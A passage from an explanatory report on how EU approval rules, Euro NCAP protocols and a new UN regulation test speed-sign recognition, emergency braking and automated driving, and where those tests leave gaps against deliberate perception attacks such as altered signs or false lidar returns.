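score = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

Here w is the share of the route that each sign governs, and c is 1 if the car displays the right limit for that sign throughout and 0 if it doesn't. A sign that isn't on the route has a weight of zero, so two cars can have identical scores even if only one of them reads a taped sign correctly. An attacker looks for a single sign with c = 0, whatever the car's average.

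A longer drive would not solve this. If a car reads 300 randomly chosen signs without a mistake, a tester can be about 95% confident that it misreads fewer than 1% of such signs. With 3,000 signs, that limit falls to 0.1%. But both figures apply only to the kind of signs found on those roads, not to signs chosen because they fooled a classifier, like the Harman team's.

Euro NCAP states no exception for damaged signs, so its drive may include some with ordinary graffiti. These would be a useful check on robustness to natural variation, like the glare and clutter that Euro NCAP adds to its braking tests. But vandals seldom test their designs on a neural network first, as someone trying to fool the car's perception might.

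The average is still a reasonable measure for its intended purpose. A car that is wrong at one event in four will mislead its driver every day without any attack, which is a more urgent problem than stickers. Frequent ordinary errors may also make an attack harder to notice, since a driver who often sees absurd limits on the dashboard has little reason to report another.

### Maps and sensor fusion

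A carmaker could reply that a modern car does not depend on a single sign, because if the map gives 50 and the camera reads 80, the software can keep the 50. The European Commission considers a camera combined with satellite positioning and up-to-date maps to be the state of the art and the most reliable option. Yousif Al-Ani, an engineer at Thatcham Research, also recommends that cars filter out readings that are not recognised limits in the country concerned. According to Awan, all three of Thatcham's cars displayed limits that do not exist in the UK, including 100 mph. A filter would remove those, but it would not catch a Belgian 30 that someone had turned into an 80, because both are ordinary limits there.

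Maps help most when a sign is hidden. If stickers make the camera miss a permanent sign, the map still contains the limit. False signs are harder to defend against, partly because of the approval rules. The European Commission wants signs on the road that show a number to take precedence over any other information in the car, because the map may not include the latest roadworks. The sign test enforces this, since a car would fail if it used its map's limit instead of the one on a sign the technical service had just put up. To win approval, a car must therefore accept unexpected signs, and someone planting a false sign relies on that.

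Neither procedure measures how much a map protects against an altered sign. The EU sign test removes the signs from the map, so it mainly tests the camera alone. On both road drives, the camera and the map work together, and the score does not show whether one corrected the other. Having both also does not guarantee accuracy on ordinary roads. Euro NCAP describes the hybrid version of the MG ZS as combining map limits with live camera input, yet the ZS did worst in Thatcham's tests. To measure the map's protection, a tester would have to drive past the same altered sign twice, once with the true limit in the car's map and once without it.

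## Emergency braking: approval tests and Euro NCAP's robustness layers

Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a car's sensors detect a likely collision. Perception errors are more dangerous here than on a speed-limit display, because the car acts on them before the driver can correct it. An attacker could try to make the car miss a stationary vehicle and drive into it, or brake hard for something that isn't there and get hit from behind.

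UN Regulation 152 sets the approval requirements for emergency braking in cars and vans. It includes tests in which the vehicle must brake and false-reaction tests in which it must not brake for something harmless. Euro NCAP rates the same function in a wider range of situations, and since January 2026 it has also awarded points for what it calls robustness.

### Approval beyond fixed test points

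In *Automatic Braking Systems and Blind Spot as Examples for New Approaches*, Seiniger explains why a few fixed tests are enough for mechanical parts but not for software. The faster a car hits a barrier, the more it crumples, so a test at the highest speed also covers the lower ones. But braking software could stop the car at 60 km/h and fail at 40 km/h, or fail when the target stands slightly to one side. Seiniger cites the 2015 emissions scandal, in which cars worked as required during approval but not on the road, as an example of designing for the test.

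Seiniger, of Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, takes most of his examples from version 02 of Regulation 131, which covers lorries and buses. He treats Regulation 152 as part of the same reform, but changes to it were still pending when he wrote, so the figures below apply only to heavy vehicles.

Regulation 131 sets a maximum impact speed for each approach speed. When a heavy lorry closes on the vehicle ahead at up to 70 km/h, it must avoid a collision. At 80 km/h it may hit the other vehicle at no more than 28 km/h, and at 100 km/h at no more than 54 km/h. For a moving target, the technical service runs standard tests at closing speeds of 20, 70 and 78 km/h. If the lorry can't reach the speed needed for the last test, the service runs that test at the lorry's top speed. The service may also test any other speed or condition within the required range if it considers this justified.

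These limits apply only in fairly good conditions. The road must be flat and dry, the light at least 1,000 lux, and the weather free of heavy rain, dense fog and snow. The target must not have an extreme shape or an unusually weak radar reflection, and the traffic situation must be unambiguous. Seiniger points out that the exclusions do not mention guardrails, signposts or lane markings, so the lorry must still perform fully near them.

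Most perception attacks would fall outside these conditions. A laser aimed at the camera would probably count as extreme blinding, and a radar-absorbing cover would make the target count as extreme. Outside these conditions, the regulation requires only that the system does not switch itself off or change its strategy unreasonably.

Seiniger suggests how to check this when the road is slippery. The highest speed at which a vehicle can avoid a stationary target is approximately

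v = 2d(T − t/2)

Here d is the deceleration, T is the time left before the collision when braking begins, and t is the time the brakes take to reach full force. If the road allows only half the usual deceleration and the system brakes at the same moment, v also halves. A lorry that can avoid a collision from 70 km/h on a dry road should therefore manage about 35 km/h on the slippery one. If it manages only 20 km/h, the system probably changed its strategy and braked later.

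There is no such formula for a disturbed sensor. The system may detect the target late or not at all, and Seiniger writes that only individual experiments could then show whether it had changed its strategy. A technical service could put a deceptive pattern on a target and see the lorry hit it, but would struggle to prove that the lorry did not comply with the rules.

### False reactions and later checks

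Regulators also have to limit false braking. According to Seiniger, this is the main reason they restricted the full requirement to unambiguous situations. Regulation 151, on blind-spot warnings for lorries, includes a simple test for false reactions. The lorry drives past a traffic sign, and the cyclist warning must not activate.

This is a useful test of ordinary reliability, but the sign does not imitate a cyclist. A ghost vehicle made from false lidar returns, or a pedestrian projected onto the road, imitates something the car is supposed to brake for. A car could therefore ignore every harmless object in a false-reaction test and still brake for such an imitation.

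A technical service that is free to choose test conditions might choose easy ones. EU market surveillance is meant to compensate for this by letting authorities in other member states, or the Commission's Joint Research Centre, test under different conditions. In *Assessment of the current requirements and testing procedures of Regulation no. 131*, Re, Kriston and colleagues describe one such campaign, in which the Joint Research Centre tested emergency braking on three heavy vehicles, both to compare their performance and to find shortcomings in the requirements.

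### Predictions and verification tests

Euro NCAP also tests a range of conditions, which it divides into a grid. The scenarios in version 1.2 of its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), published in July, involve cars, motorcycles, pedestrians and cyclists and carry 60 points in total. About 80% of the points are for the standard range, the basic version of each scenario. Another 10% are for the extended range, which adds harder speeds and impact positions, and the last 10% are for robustness layers, which add variations such as glare or clutter to a standard scenario.

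In one of the simplest scenarios, which Euro NCAP calls CCRs, the car drives towards the back of a stationary vehicle. It approaches at eight speeds, from 10 to 80 km/h, and is lined up for seven impact positions, from a direct hit to one that only clips a corner. This gives 56 combinations, or cells. At up to 50 km/h the car must brake by itself. At higher speeds the manufacturer can rely on a warning instead, and a robot presses the brake 1.2 seconds after the warning to imitate a driver.

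Before testing, the manufacturer predicts a result for every cell and gives it a colour. For a test at 60 km/h, green means no collision, yellow an impact at up to 10 km/h, orange up to 20, brown up to 30, and red anything faster. In the standard range, these colours earn 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% of the cell's value. The manufacturer can base its predictions on simulations or state them without evidence, which Euro NCAP calls a self-claim.

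The laboratory then drives a random selection of the cells, excluding those the manufacturer marked red. In CCRs, it tests three cells from the standard range and two from the extended range. A manufacturer that self-claimed its results keeps its full standard-range score if all three standard-range tests match the predictions, and 67% if two do. If only one does, it loses the whole score, whereas a manufacturer that used approved simulations keeps a third.

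This is a sensible way to discourage exaggeration, because the manufacturer doesn't know which cells the laboratory will choose. It is less suited to finding rare weaknesses. If a car failed in one of the 56 cells without the manufacturer knowing, five random tests would find the failure only about one time in ten.

Failures that occur only on some runs may also escape. When a test without a robustness layer falls short of the prediction, the laboratory may run it twice more at the manufacturer's expense, and the car passes if both extra runs succeed. If the car succeeds on any run with probability p, and the runs are independent, its chance of passing is

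p + (1 − p)p²

A car that stops correctly in 80% of runs would pass about 93% of the time. The rule is fair to the manufacturer because a robot or dummy can also cause a bad run. But an attacker would be interested in the 20% of runs in which the car fails to stop correctly.

### A clear track

Tests in the standard and extended ranges take place in conditions that make perception easy. Euro NCAP requires a dry track, no rain or snow, and visibility of more than a kilometre. In daytime tests the light must be even and brighter than 2,000 lux, without strong shadows other than those of the car and the target. The car may not drive directly towards or away from the sun when it is shining.

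The surroundings must be plain as well. Unless the scenario calls for them, no other vehicles, objects or people that might disturb the car's sensors can be near its path, and the car may not pass under bridges or overhead signs. The background must be plain, such as open track, simple fencing or vegetation, without highly reflective surfaces or shapes that resemble a vehicle. On request, the laboratory will first drive the new car for up to 100 km on ordinary roads to calibrate its sensors.

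These rules exclude most of what an attacker would use. A mirror, a cardboard outline of a car or a picture on a fence would make the test invalid. The rules make comparisons between cars fair, because a stray reflection could otherwise affect only one of them. But they also mean that a good score in the basic tests is little evidence of how a car would cope with a misleading background.

### Why Euro NCAP added robustness

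Palao, Schram and colleagues admit in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that plain conditions are a weakness of the older tests. They write that manufacturers can optimise systems for a narrow set of tests, which may then score well but do worse after small, realistic changes.

Their early research supports this concern. Some cars that scored highly in the plain scenario braked much less effectively when the team placed traffic cones along the route, parked a car near the crossing or partly hid the pedestrian. The team also tried four cars against variations including a pedestrian dummy in a high-visibility jacket, another in a dark dress, and a target car turned at different angles. The paper calls one variation "cones / misleading road marking layout", which comes close to a deceptive scene, although the purpose was to make the test more realistic.

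Changes to the target's speed, path or starting position affected performance more often than changes to what the car saw. Palao and colleagues caution that it is too early to call perception the lesser problem, since some changes to the scene were critical for particular cars. Their study was exploratory, and they did not adopt every variation they tried.

They chose variations for their relevance to the causes of real crashes, their difficulty, and how reliably a laboratory could repeat them. Adriano Palao, Euro NCAP's technical manager for driver assistance, told Auto Express that the organisation is careful to add only scenarios that can happen in real life. This is a reasonable way to spend a limited test budget, but perception attacks will struggle to qualify because crash databases are unlikely to identify any crash as the result of one.

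### Eight layers for a stationary car

The protocol divides robustness layers into two groups. "Decision and control" layers change how the target moves or how the test car is driven, while perception layers change what the car's sensors receive. Eight layers apply to the CCRs scenario.

| Layer | Variation | Manufacturer's evidence | Laboratory test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver input | A person takes over the steering and accelerator before the crash | Conditions in which a driver overrides the system | Routine, if selected |
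| Heading | Target turned by −10° or +20° | Simulation or self-claim | Routine, if selected |
| Target type | For example, a van or lorry instead of a car | Field data | None |
| Appearance | Different colour, accessories or shape | Field data | None |
| Weather | Rain, fog, dirt, ice or moisture | Field data | None |
| Sun glare | Low sun | Field data | None |
| Night | Darkness, with realistic lights on the target | Field data | Only at Euro NCAP's request |
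| Clutter | Another vehicle beside the target | Field data | Only at Euro NCAP's request |

CCRs carries 1.5 points, of which 0.15 are for robustness. A manufacturer can earn them only if the car scores at least half of the standard-range points. The 0.15 points are divided equally among the applicable layers, so each layer the manufacturer claims is worth

0.15 / 8 = 0.01875 points

The laboratory routinely tests only two layers, driver input and heading, and picks one at random if the manufacturer has claimed both. It then runs the standard-range tests with that layer added. If the car does worse than predicted, it fails the layer, and the laboratory continues without that layer. A layer that fails in two scenarios with the same kind of road user fails in all scenarios with that kind.

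The six perception layers are worth 0.1125 points in total, or three-quarters of the robustness score for CCRs. Notes in the protocol's appendix exclude night and clutter from the random selection, as well as headlamp glare and obstruction in the scenarios that include them, so the laboratory tests these layers only if Euro NCAP's secretariat asks. For some of these tests, the laboratory would draw a case from Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026). A car would pass a test in headlamp glare or darkness as long as its result was not red, so it could pass despite hitting the target at reduced speed.

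Across all the frontal scenarios, robustness is worth 6 of the 60 points. About 4.3 of those 6 are for perception layers, and about 3 are for the four layers that the laboratory never tests: target type, appearance, weather and sun glare. A manufacturer can therefore earn about 5% of the frontal score for robustness that nobody outside the company has checked on a track.

That is too little to give a poor car a good rating, but it also gives manufacturers little reason to improve. Palao and colleagues acknowledge that a car with limited robustness can still get a moderate to good rating, and they expect the weighting to increase in later versions.

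### What counts as field data

For perception layers, the manufacturer has to show from real-world driving that the function remains available, meaning that it can detect and classify objects, or that it achieves a specific level of performance. The details are in Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026). The form asks for:

- the car's sensors, their positions and any aids such as heating
- how the manufacturer collected its data, for example with test drivers or from customers' cars
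- the distance driven and the shares of road types, night driving and weather
- how often the system detected relevant objects, classified them correctly and braked without good reason

None of these figures has a minimum value. The manufacturer may leave fields blank if the information is unavailable or commercially sensitive, and may submit other kinds of evidence instead. Euro NCAP states that it wants to judge whether each manufacturer has made reasonable efforts to validate its system, not to compare manufacturers' figures. Some loss of performance is acceptable if the manufacturer can explain it and the function does not become fully unavailable.

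The form also allows results from the "perception training dataset", described there as targeted driving in varied conditions. If the software was trained on these recordings, it will probably have a higher detection rate on them than on new roads. A cautious assessor would give more weight to data from drives the developers had not used.

The manufacturer must also supply at least three video clips, each three to five seconds long, for each kind of road user and layer it claims, showing the system classifying the object. A manufacturer that claimed everything on the form, including the recognition of lane boundaries, would need 93 clips, or less than eight minutes of video in total. Manufacturers choose their own clips, so the clips can show that the system sometimes recognises a pedestrian in the rain but not how often it fails to. The clips don't have to show the car braking, but the manufacturer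 must declare that the system's collision-avoidance strategy stays the same in these conditions.

The appearance layer is closest to a perception attack. An early draft of Euro NCAP's scheme listed reflective and dark clothing among the variations for pedestrians. The Honda and Mazda failed to handle reflective strips in the IIHS tests. Under the final rules, a manufacturer could support a claim for pedestrians with clips of people in ordinary coats, because neither the protocol nor the form specifies what they must wear.

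Palao and colleagues defend the use of field data on the grounds that a laboratory can't schedule fog or low sun, while a manufacturer's cars may drive through both thousands of times. They accept that the programme is "not fully independent" in this area, and describe the arrangement as temporary while they look for alternatives. The argument is convincing for weather but less so for appearance, because their own team had already changed a dummy's clothes and tested the result on a track.

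Neither Euro NCAP's 2,000 km road drive nor even a large set of field data is likely to include patterns designed to fool the car. A manufacturer that has tested such patterns could include the results, since Euro NCAP welcomes alternative evidence on the form. But the form doesn't request these results, and a manufacturer that has never tested an attack loses no points.

### Braking for nothing

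A car that brakes for every possible obstacle is easy to make but would be intolerable to drive. Any test that rewards early and strong braking must therefore also check for false braking.

If a car travelling at 40 km/h or more reduces its speed by more than 35 km/h, Euro NCAP requires a dossier from the manufacturer showing that the system rarely brakes falsely in real traffic. This rule directly follows the scoring chart for head-on collisions, so it probably applies to those scenarios and not to CCRs. Euro NCAP may check the dossier with "True Negative" tests, in which the car should not brake. The protocol does not describe any of these tests or set a limit on false reactions.

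The head-on scenarios are also among those the laboratory does not normally drive, because the target platforms have limits and the tests risk damage and injury. Manufacturers submit simulations or their own track results for a random selection of cases, although Euro NCAP can still run a physical test. For these scenarios, the manufacturer may therefore supply the evidence both that the car brakes when it should and that it doesn't brake when it shouldn't.

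The field data form defines a false positive as braking for an object that does not exist, or for a real one that is outside the car's path. Braking for a projected pedestrian would fit this definition. But projected pedestrians are presumably very rare in the manufacturer's driving, so the false-positive rate would hardly change even if the car braked for every one.

### Real trailers

Euro NCAP has shown that emergency braking results can depend heavily on the choice of target. Its study of cars running into the back of trailers (Euro NCAP, 2026) compared braking in front of its standard dummy car with braking in front of real vehicles, including curtain-sided trailers, skeletal trailers (bare frames for carrying containers) and the protection vehicles that shield roadworks. All the cars tested had both a camera and radar.

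The cars detected the standard dummy every time. They detected the real vehicles less often "in several cases", and the newest systems did better than older ones. *HGV crash testing*, from National Highways, which runs England's main roads, also reports that older systems did not consistently recognise the backs of trailers, so the brakes did not always come on. National Highways started the study after analysing collisions.

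Euro NCAP's announcement does not state how many cars it tested, how often it repeated each run, or at what speeds. It also gives no detection rate for the trailers, so readers cannot tell whether the older cars missed them occasionally or most of the time. According to the announcement, about 400 deaths a year in the EU and UK may be linked to collisions in which a car slides under a lorry or trailer. That figure covers all such collisions, whether or not the car had automatic braking.

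The study also included crash tests, with the cars' driver-assistance systems switched off. In an offset crash at 56 km/h, the back of one trailer cut through the passenger compartment of a car with a five-star rating. Even if the newest braking systems detect them reliably, Euro NCAP estimates that it will take more than 15 years before most cars on the road can avoid stationary trailers.

The detection results don't prove that manufacturers designed their older systems for the dummy, because they may just have trained the software on many more cars than trailers, and the dummy looks like a car. In either case, a perfect record with the standard target did not carry over to another large, common object in the same place. Nobody had disguised the trailers, whereas an attacker could choose or alter an object to make it harder to detect.

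In the current protocol, a failure to recognise lorries would fall under the target type layer. Euro NCAP gives vans and lorries as examples but does not mention trailers. In CCRs the layer is worth less than 0.02 points, which the manufacturer can earn with field data alone. The trailer study suggests that target type can be tested physically, at least on a small scale.

### The case for standard targets

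Despite these limits, Euro NCAP has good reasons to use standard targets. They are safe to hit, and they follow international standards for their shape and how they appear to sensors, so laboratories in different countries can get comparable results. With real lorries, small differences in paint, load or position could affect the result. To keep results comparable, Euro NCAP also lets the car exceed the specified speed by no more than 1 km/h and, on a straight approach, drift no more than 5 cm from its path.

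This precision matters because the ratings compare cars. Euro NCAP assessed more than 120 vehicles in 2025, and buyers need to know that one car scored higher because it braked better, not because it faced an easier target. A manufacturer could reasonably challenge a low score if the laboratory had chosen a different obstacle for each car.

Artificial targets can also put a car at a disadvantage. Seiniger notes that they can never fully represent reality and can lead to malfunctions, so he wants rules for repeating failed tests. An altered dummy would make this problem worse, because the manufacturer could argue that its car had correctly recognised that the object was not a person.

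A test can be repeatable even if the target's appearance changes. Palao and colleagues could change the dummy's clothes while keeping its path, its speed and the track the same, and could present the same jacket to all four cars. A laboratory could do the same with a printed pattern. It would be harder to decide whether to publish the pattern, because manufacturers could train their software on a published one but would find it difficult to contest a low score based on an unpublished one.

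## Scenario tests for approving automated driving systems

Emergency braking assists a driver who should be watching the road. A driverless vehicle has nobody to overrule a false detection, so its approval has to cover the whole driving task. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's approval rules for driverless vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route, and for automated valet parking, in which a car drives through a car park and parks itself.

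The EU has so far admitted these vehicles under a small-series scheme, which limits registrations to 1,500 per vehicle type each year. In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added detailed tests for automated valet parking, to prepare for approving vehicles with this feature in unlimited numbers.

### Documents and audit

The manufacturer first defines the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the system can drive, such as the area, road types, weather and time of day. It then describes the system to the approval authority, including the position of each sensor, the working range of every input and the response to failures. It must also declare that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with a manually driven vehicle doing a similar job.

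The regulation suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one in ten million hours, as a possible target. Road testing alone can't prove before approval that a system meets this target. To be 95% confident, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death, which would take 1,500 vehicles five and a half years at ten hours a day. Manufacturers therefore rely on hazard analysis, simulation and a limited number of physical tests.

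Such a target is also insensitive to rare attacks. Suppose someone attacks a vehicle's perception once in every ten million hours of driving, and one attack in a hundred kills one person. That adds 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, or 1% of the target, even if the vehicle misreads the scene during every attack. The manufacturer must also show that the risk in each safety-relevant scenario is no higher than with a human driver. This requirement could expose a weakness to attack, but only if the scenarios include an attack.

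The hazard analysis would be the natural place to consider an altered sign. It must cover false or missing perception of the surroundings, foreseeable misuse by other road users and "intentional tampering" with the system. However, the manufacturer can keep this analysis on its own premises, where the authority may inspect it, so someone reading the authority's file might not learn whether the manufacturer had considered an altered sign.

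The authority uses sampling to check whether the safety argument is logical and whether the manufacturer has put it into practice. It also audits the manufacturer's safety management system, which covers how the company designs and tests vehicles, tracks failures and monitors vehicles after sale. The resulting certificate lasts up to three years, and the authority can withdraw it earlier.

One audit requirement is good communication between the departments responsible for safety and cybersecurity. This is useful because both departments can easily overlook a perception attack. Safety engineers may regard it as a security problem, and security engineers may concentrate on the car's computers and networks.

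### Simulation and its limits

A manufacturer may use simulation for situations that are hard to stage on a track or road, provided it can show the simulation is credible. It has to document its assumptions, check the code for errors and find out which inputs affect the results most. It then compares simulated and real runs using measures such as the detection rate, the distance to other vehicles or when braking begins. Finally, it estimates the remaining uncertainty and adds a safety margin.

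All this goes into a "simulation handbook", which the authority assesses and may check with physical tests. The assessment determines which uses of the simulation are acceptable. Simulation can't replace the physical tests that the regulation prescribes.

A simulation that is credible for ordinary traffic may not be credible for attacks. Its lidar model could accurately reproduce reflections from cars and pedestrians but not the effect of an attacker's laser pulses. To validate the model for laser attacks, the manufacturer would need to fire a real laser at a real sensor. The attacks that Wang and colleagues tried worked far less often on production cars than on research models, so an unvalidated simulation would be weak evidence of whether a vehicle can resist an attack.

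The regulation mentions one technique that an attack test could use. In "sensor stimulation", testers feed artificial signals to a component, for example to introduce other road users during a track test. The technique resembles creating a ghost vehicle, but the car is supposed to avoid the simulated vehicle, so a car that recognised the signal as fake and drove on would fail.

### How authorities choose physical tests

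The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has published guidance on the regulation, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*. In its second addendum, which covers testing, Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues (2025) explain that the manufacturer carries out most of the tests. The authority agrees the test parameters with the manufacturer, then selects which tests to witness or run, itself or through a technical service. The authority must do some physical testing, but Ciuffo and colleagues give no minimum number of tests and let the authority decide how much to do.

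The regulation itself appears stricter. Under it, the authority "shall conduct or shall witness at least" the listed tests that are relevant to the vehicle. Ciuffo and colleagues write that the authority isn't meant to conduct them all, which is compatible with this wording if the authority witnesses the rest. But they also let the authority choose which tests to witness, so an authority that follows their guidance may conduct or witness only some of the tests. The guidance is voluntary, and the regulation prevails if the two conflict.

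The same division of work applies to traffic rules. The manufacturer must provide evidence that the vehicle obeys them in every EU country where it is meant to operate, but the authority doesn't have to test it in each one.

### Scenarios and parameters

The prescribed tests take place partly on a track and partly on public roads. The table gives the main ones that bear on perception.

| Scenario | What the tester can vary | Required result |
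|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | Closing speed, gap, sideways speed, acceleration; car, motorcycle or bicycle | No collision above a calculated time limit |
| Cut-out (the vehicle ahead swerves and reveals an obstacle) | Car, motorcycle, pedestrian, blocked lane or several obstacles | No collision, within the limits for the scenario |
| Braking vehicle ahead | Speed, road curvature, position in lane; braking at 6 m/s² or more | Safe distance and no collision |
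| Unobstructed pedestrian crossing | Vehicle speed up to 60 km/h, pedestrian speed up to 5 km/h, nearby objects such as a ball | No collision |
| Obstructed pedestrian crossing | Vehicle speed, timing and position | Impact speed at least 20 km/h lower |
| Harmless object, such as a manhole lid or small branch | Vehicle speed, with or without a vehicle ahead | No emergency braking above 5 m/s² |
| Speed-limit signs on the road | Different limits | Vehicle adapts its speed |

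Testers can also vary the load, light and weather within the operational design domain. The regulation allows testers to use Euro NCAP's scenarios as guidance for pedestrians and cyclists. They may replace real road users with soft targets, but the targets must have the characteristics relevant to the sensors.

The test with a harmless object limits false braking, but neither it nor the false-reaction test for lorries uses an object that imitates a hazard.

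UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping with a driver who can take over, uses similar track tests, including lane keeping, a blocked lane, a braking vehicle ahead, a cut-in and a cut-out. The EU regulation takes its lane-change parameters and its motorway scenarios with crossing pedestrians from Regulation 157. These scenarios test how a car responds to real road users and obstacles and don't require a tester to deceive its sensors.

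### A cut-in step by step

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 50 km/h when a car from the next lane cuts in ahead of it at 20 km/h. The closing speed is 30 km/h, or 8.33 m/s. The time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed. The driverless car must avoid a collision if this time is longer than

T = v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the closing speed and β is the maximum deceleration, which the regulation sets at 6 m/s² for a vehicle with seated, belted passengers. The time needed to start braking is ρ, set at 0.1 seconds, and the time for the brakes to reach full force is τ, set at 0.3 seconds. This gives

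T = 8.33/12 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.94 seconds

which corresponds to a gap of about 7.9 metres. If passengers are standing, the car can't brake as hard without throwing them over. The regulation then assumes 2.4 m/s² and a τ of 0.12 seconds, and the limit becomes 1.90 seconds, or 15.8 metres.

Timing starts when the car cutting in is more than 30 cm into the lane, and the requirement applies only if that car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. A tester can vary the closing speed and the gap, have the other car accelerate or brake, or replace it with a bicycle. The tests must include some cut-ins that leave too little time to avoid a collision.

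If an attack on the lidar delayed detection by half a second, the driverless car at the limit of 0.94 seconds would travel an extra 4.2 metres towards the other car before braking, and hit it at a closing speed of about 25 km/h. A car could pass every listed cut-in test and still be vulnerable to this attack, because in those tests the sensors receive unaltered signals from a real target.

The other car would still be clearly visible, so the duty to avoid a collision, read literally, would still apply. As with the speed-limit signs, the requirement may cover an attack that no prescribed test reproduces.

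The obstructed pedestrian test comes closer to simulating an attack, since an object such as a parked van hides the person from the sensors. But the car can detect the van and slow down in case someone steps out from behind it. If an attacker removes a pedestrian from the lidar data, the road looks empty.

### Mentions of tampering and interference

Neither the 2022 regulation nor the 2026 amendment mentions altered signs, false sensor signals, deliberately blinded cameras or malicious actors. Several provisions come close to covering these threats, but they create different obligations.

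| Subject | What the rules require | Kind of provision |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional tampering with the system | The manufacturer covers it in the hazard analysis | Documentation duty |
| Cybersecurity threats to safety | The manufacturer covers them through its analysis for UN Regulation 155 | Documentation duty under cybersecurity rules |
| Unauthorised access | The manufacturer protects the system as Regulation 155 requires | Reference to cybersecurity rules |
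| Manipulation of stored data | The manufacturer protects the records, for example against erasure | Design requirement |
| "Input/sensor data malfunction" | The manufacturer demonstrates adequate robustness | General test requirement without a set procedure |
| Low sun glaring into cameras | The regulation gives it as an example of a critical scenario | Possible test of natural robustness |
| Fault in a component | The tester simulates the fault and checks the car's reaction | Physical test |

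"Tampering" seems to mean changes to the vehicle rather than something like tape on a road sign, because elsewhere the regulation's list of incidents that manufacturers must report equates it with "unauthorised modifications". Whether the references to cybersecurity cover such tape depends on Regulation 155, which governs security approval. Ciuffo and colleagues offer no guidance on the regulation's cybersecurity requirements.

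The requirement for robustness against sensor data malfunction is the best basis for an attack test, but it leaves out attacks that don't make a sensor malfunction. A camera that accurately records a taped sign is working as designed, and so is a lidar that registers an attacker's laser pulse. The error arises when software interprets the data. The regulation's definition of operational safety includes false and missed detections that occur without a technical fault, so the manufacturer is responsible for such errors even if the robustness test doesn't cover them.

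Tests of internal faults could also reproduce part of an attack. The tester applies electrical signals that imitate a component failure, and could perhaps feed the car a frozen camera image. But the regulation's template for reporting results refers to a "single failure". An attacker might deceive two sensors at once, and would choose false data plausible enough that the car would not recognise it as faulty.

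### Covered sensors and awkward objects in car parks

The 2026 tests for valet parking go further by physically interfering with perception. While the car is driving itself, the tester covers the sensors that monitor its path, to check that it reacts safely. In another test, the tester interrupts a sensor's data connection. These tests imitate dirt or a broken cable more than an attack. A covered or disconnected sensor also gives the software a fairly clear sign of trouble, which a convincing false signal would not.

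The EU rules come closest to an adversarial method in a test with "special objects". The tester places objects in the car's path that its sensors are likely to handle badly, such as one with a very uniform surface, weak contrast with the background or unusual reflectivity. The car must compensate for the limits of its sensors. The rules define no attacker, but a tester who puts a white board in front of a white wall is looking for a weakness much as an attacker would.

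This test covers only real obstacles, so it can show whether a car overlooks something but not whether it reacts to something that isn't there. It also applies only to valet parking, which has a maximum speed of 30 km/h. For other driverless vehicles, the 2022 regulation requires authorities to check situations that are critical for detection, and gives an "object difficult to detect" as an example. It lets the authorities choose the object.

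Some car parks use their own sensors to guide the vehicles. The manufacturer must ensure the security of this external information, and a test checks that valet parking will not start when the information is "not appropriate". The amendment doesn't define that term, so a tester could satisfy the wording by switching off the data. The tester could also send a false map of the car park, which would be much closer to an attack.

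### Reporting after approval

After approval, the manufacturer must report serious collisions without delay, including those in which someone needs medical assistance or an airbag deploys. It must report certain other safety problems within a month and submit a broader report every year.

Cybersecurity incidents and unauthorised modifications go in the annual report unless they also fall into a more urgent category. So if an attack made a driverless taxi brake hard for an object that wasn't there, but caused no collision, the authority might learn of it only as part of a yearly total, and only if the manufacturer recognised it as an attack.

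The data the regulation requires may not be enough to recognise an attack. The vehicle must record events such as emergency manoeuvres and collisions, with the time, position, software version and, where appropriate, the reason. It doesn't have to keep the camera images or lidar data that led to the decision. If the software braked for a ghost vehicle, the recorded reason might be a vehicle ahead. Manufacturers may well store more, but whether investigators can identify an attack then depends on what the manufacturer chose to keep.

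There is one faster route, which applies when a manufacturer changes its system because of a newly discovered scenario that poses an unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must report this within a month. A successful perception attack could count as such a scenario, and other countries' authorities would then learn of it too.

### The UN regulation

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted a wider regulation on automated driving systems at its session of 22–26 June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. It covers cars, vans, lorries, buses and some light vehicles. The United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries on 30 July and provisionally numbered the regulation 185. It takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the countries object, so it can't enter into force before the end of January 2027.

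In March, a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group described the UN regulation as relying more on safety management, the manufacturer's safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass marks, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* reports that manufacturers must use credible methods such as simulation and track tests.

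The assessor reviews the manufacturer's testing and then runs "confirmatory" tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a European Commission proposal for the accompanying guidance, under which the assessor would choose scenarios based on the system, its operational design domain and the claims in the safety case. The assessor could run them in simulation. If a manufacturer claimed in its safety case that its car resisted false lidar returns, the assessor would have a reason to test this, but less reason to do so without such a claim.

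In April 2026, the engineering body SAE proposed letting an assessor point out situations missing from the manufacturer's evidence and ask for additional tests under agreed protocols, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. These tests could include an attack, but the manufacturer would know about it in advance.

On 2 October 2026, the European Commission presented an outlook for the next phase of work on the test provisions, covering simulation, track tests and road tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The outlook lists matters the first version did not address and others that need further work.

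### Could an assessor add an attack?

Defenders of broad requirements can argue that a list of attacks would soon be out of date, and that a competent assessor can already test whatever seems necessary. The EU text supports them by allowing the authority to check any performance requirement with a test and to request scenarios the text does not list. The wording is stronger for valet parking, where the manufacturer must carry out any additional scenario the authority requests.

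Additional scenarios must fall within the operational design domain, which the manufacturer defines. A manufacturer might therefore try to exclude roads with altered signs from this domain. But the regulation also requires the car to detect when it is outside the domain and to stop safely, so the car would still have to recognise that someone had altered the sign, which the attack is meant to prevent.

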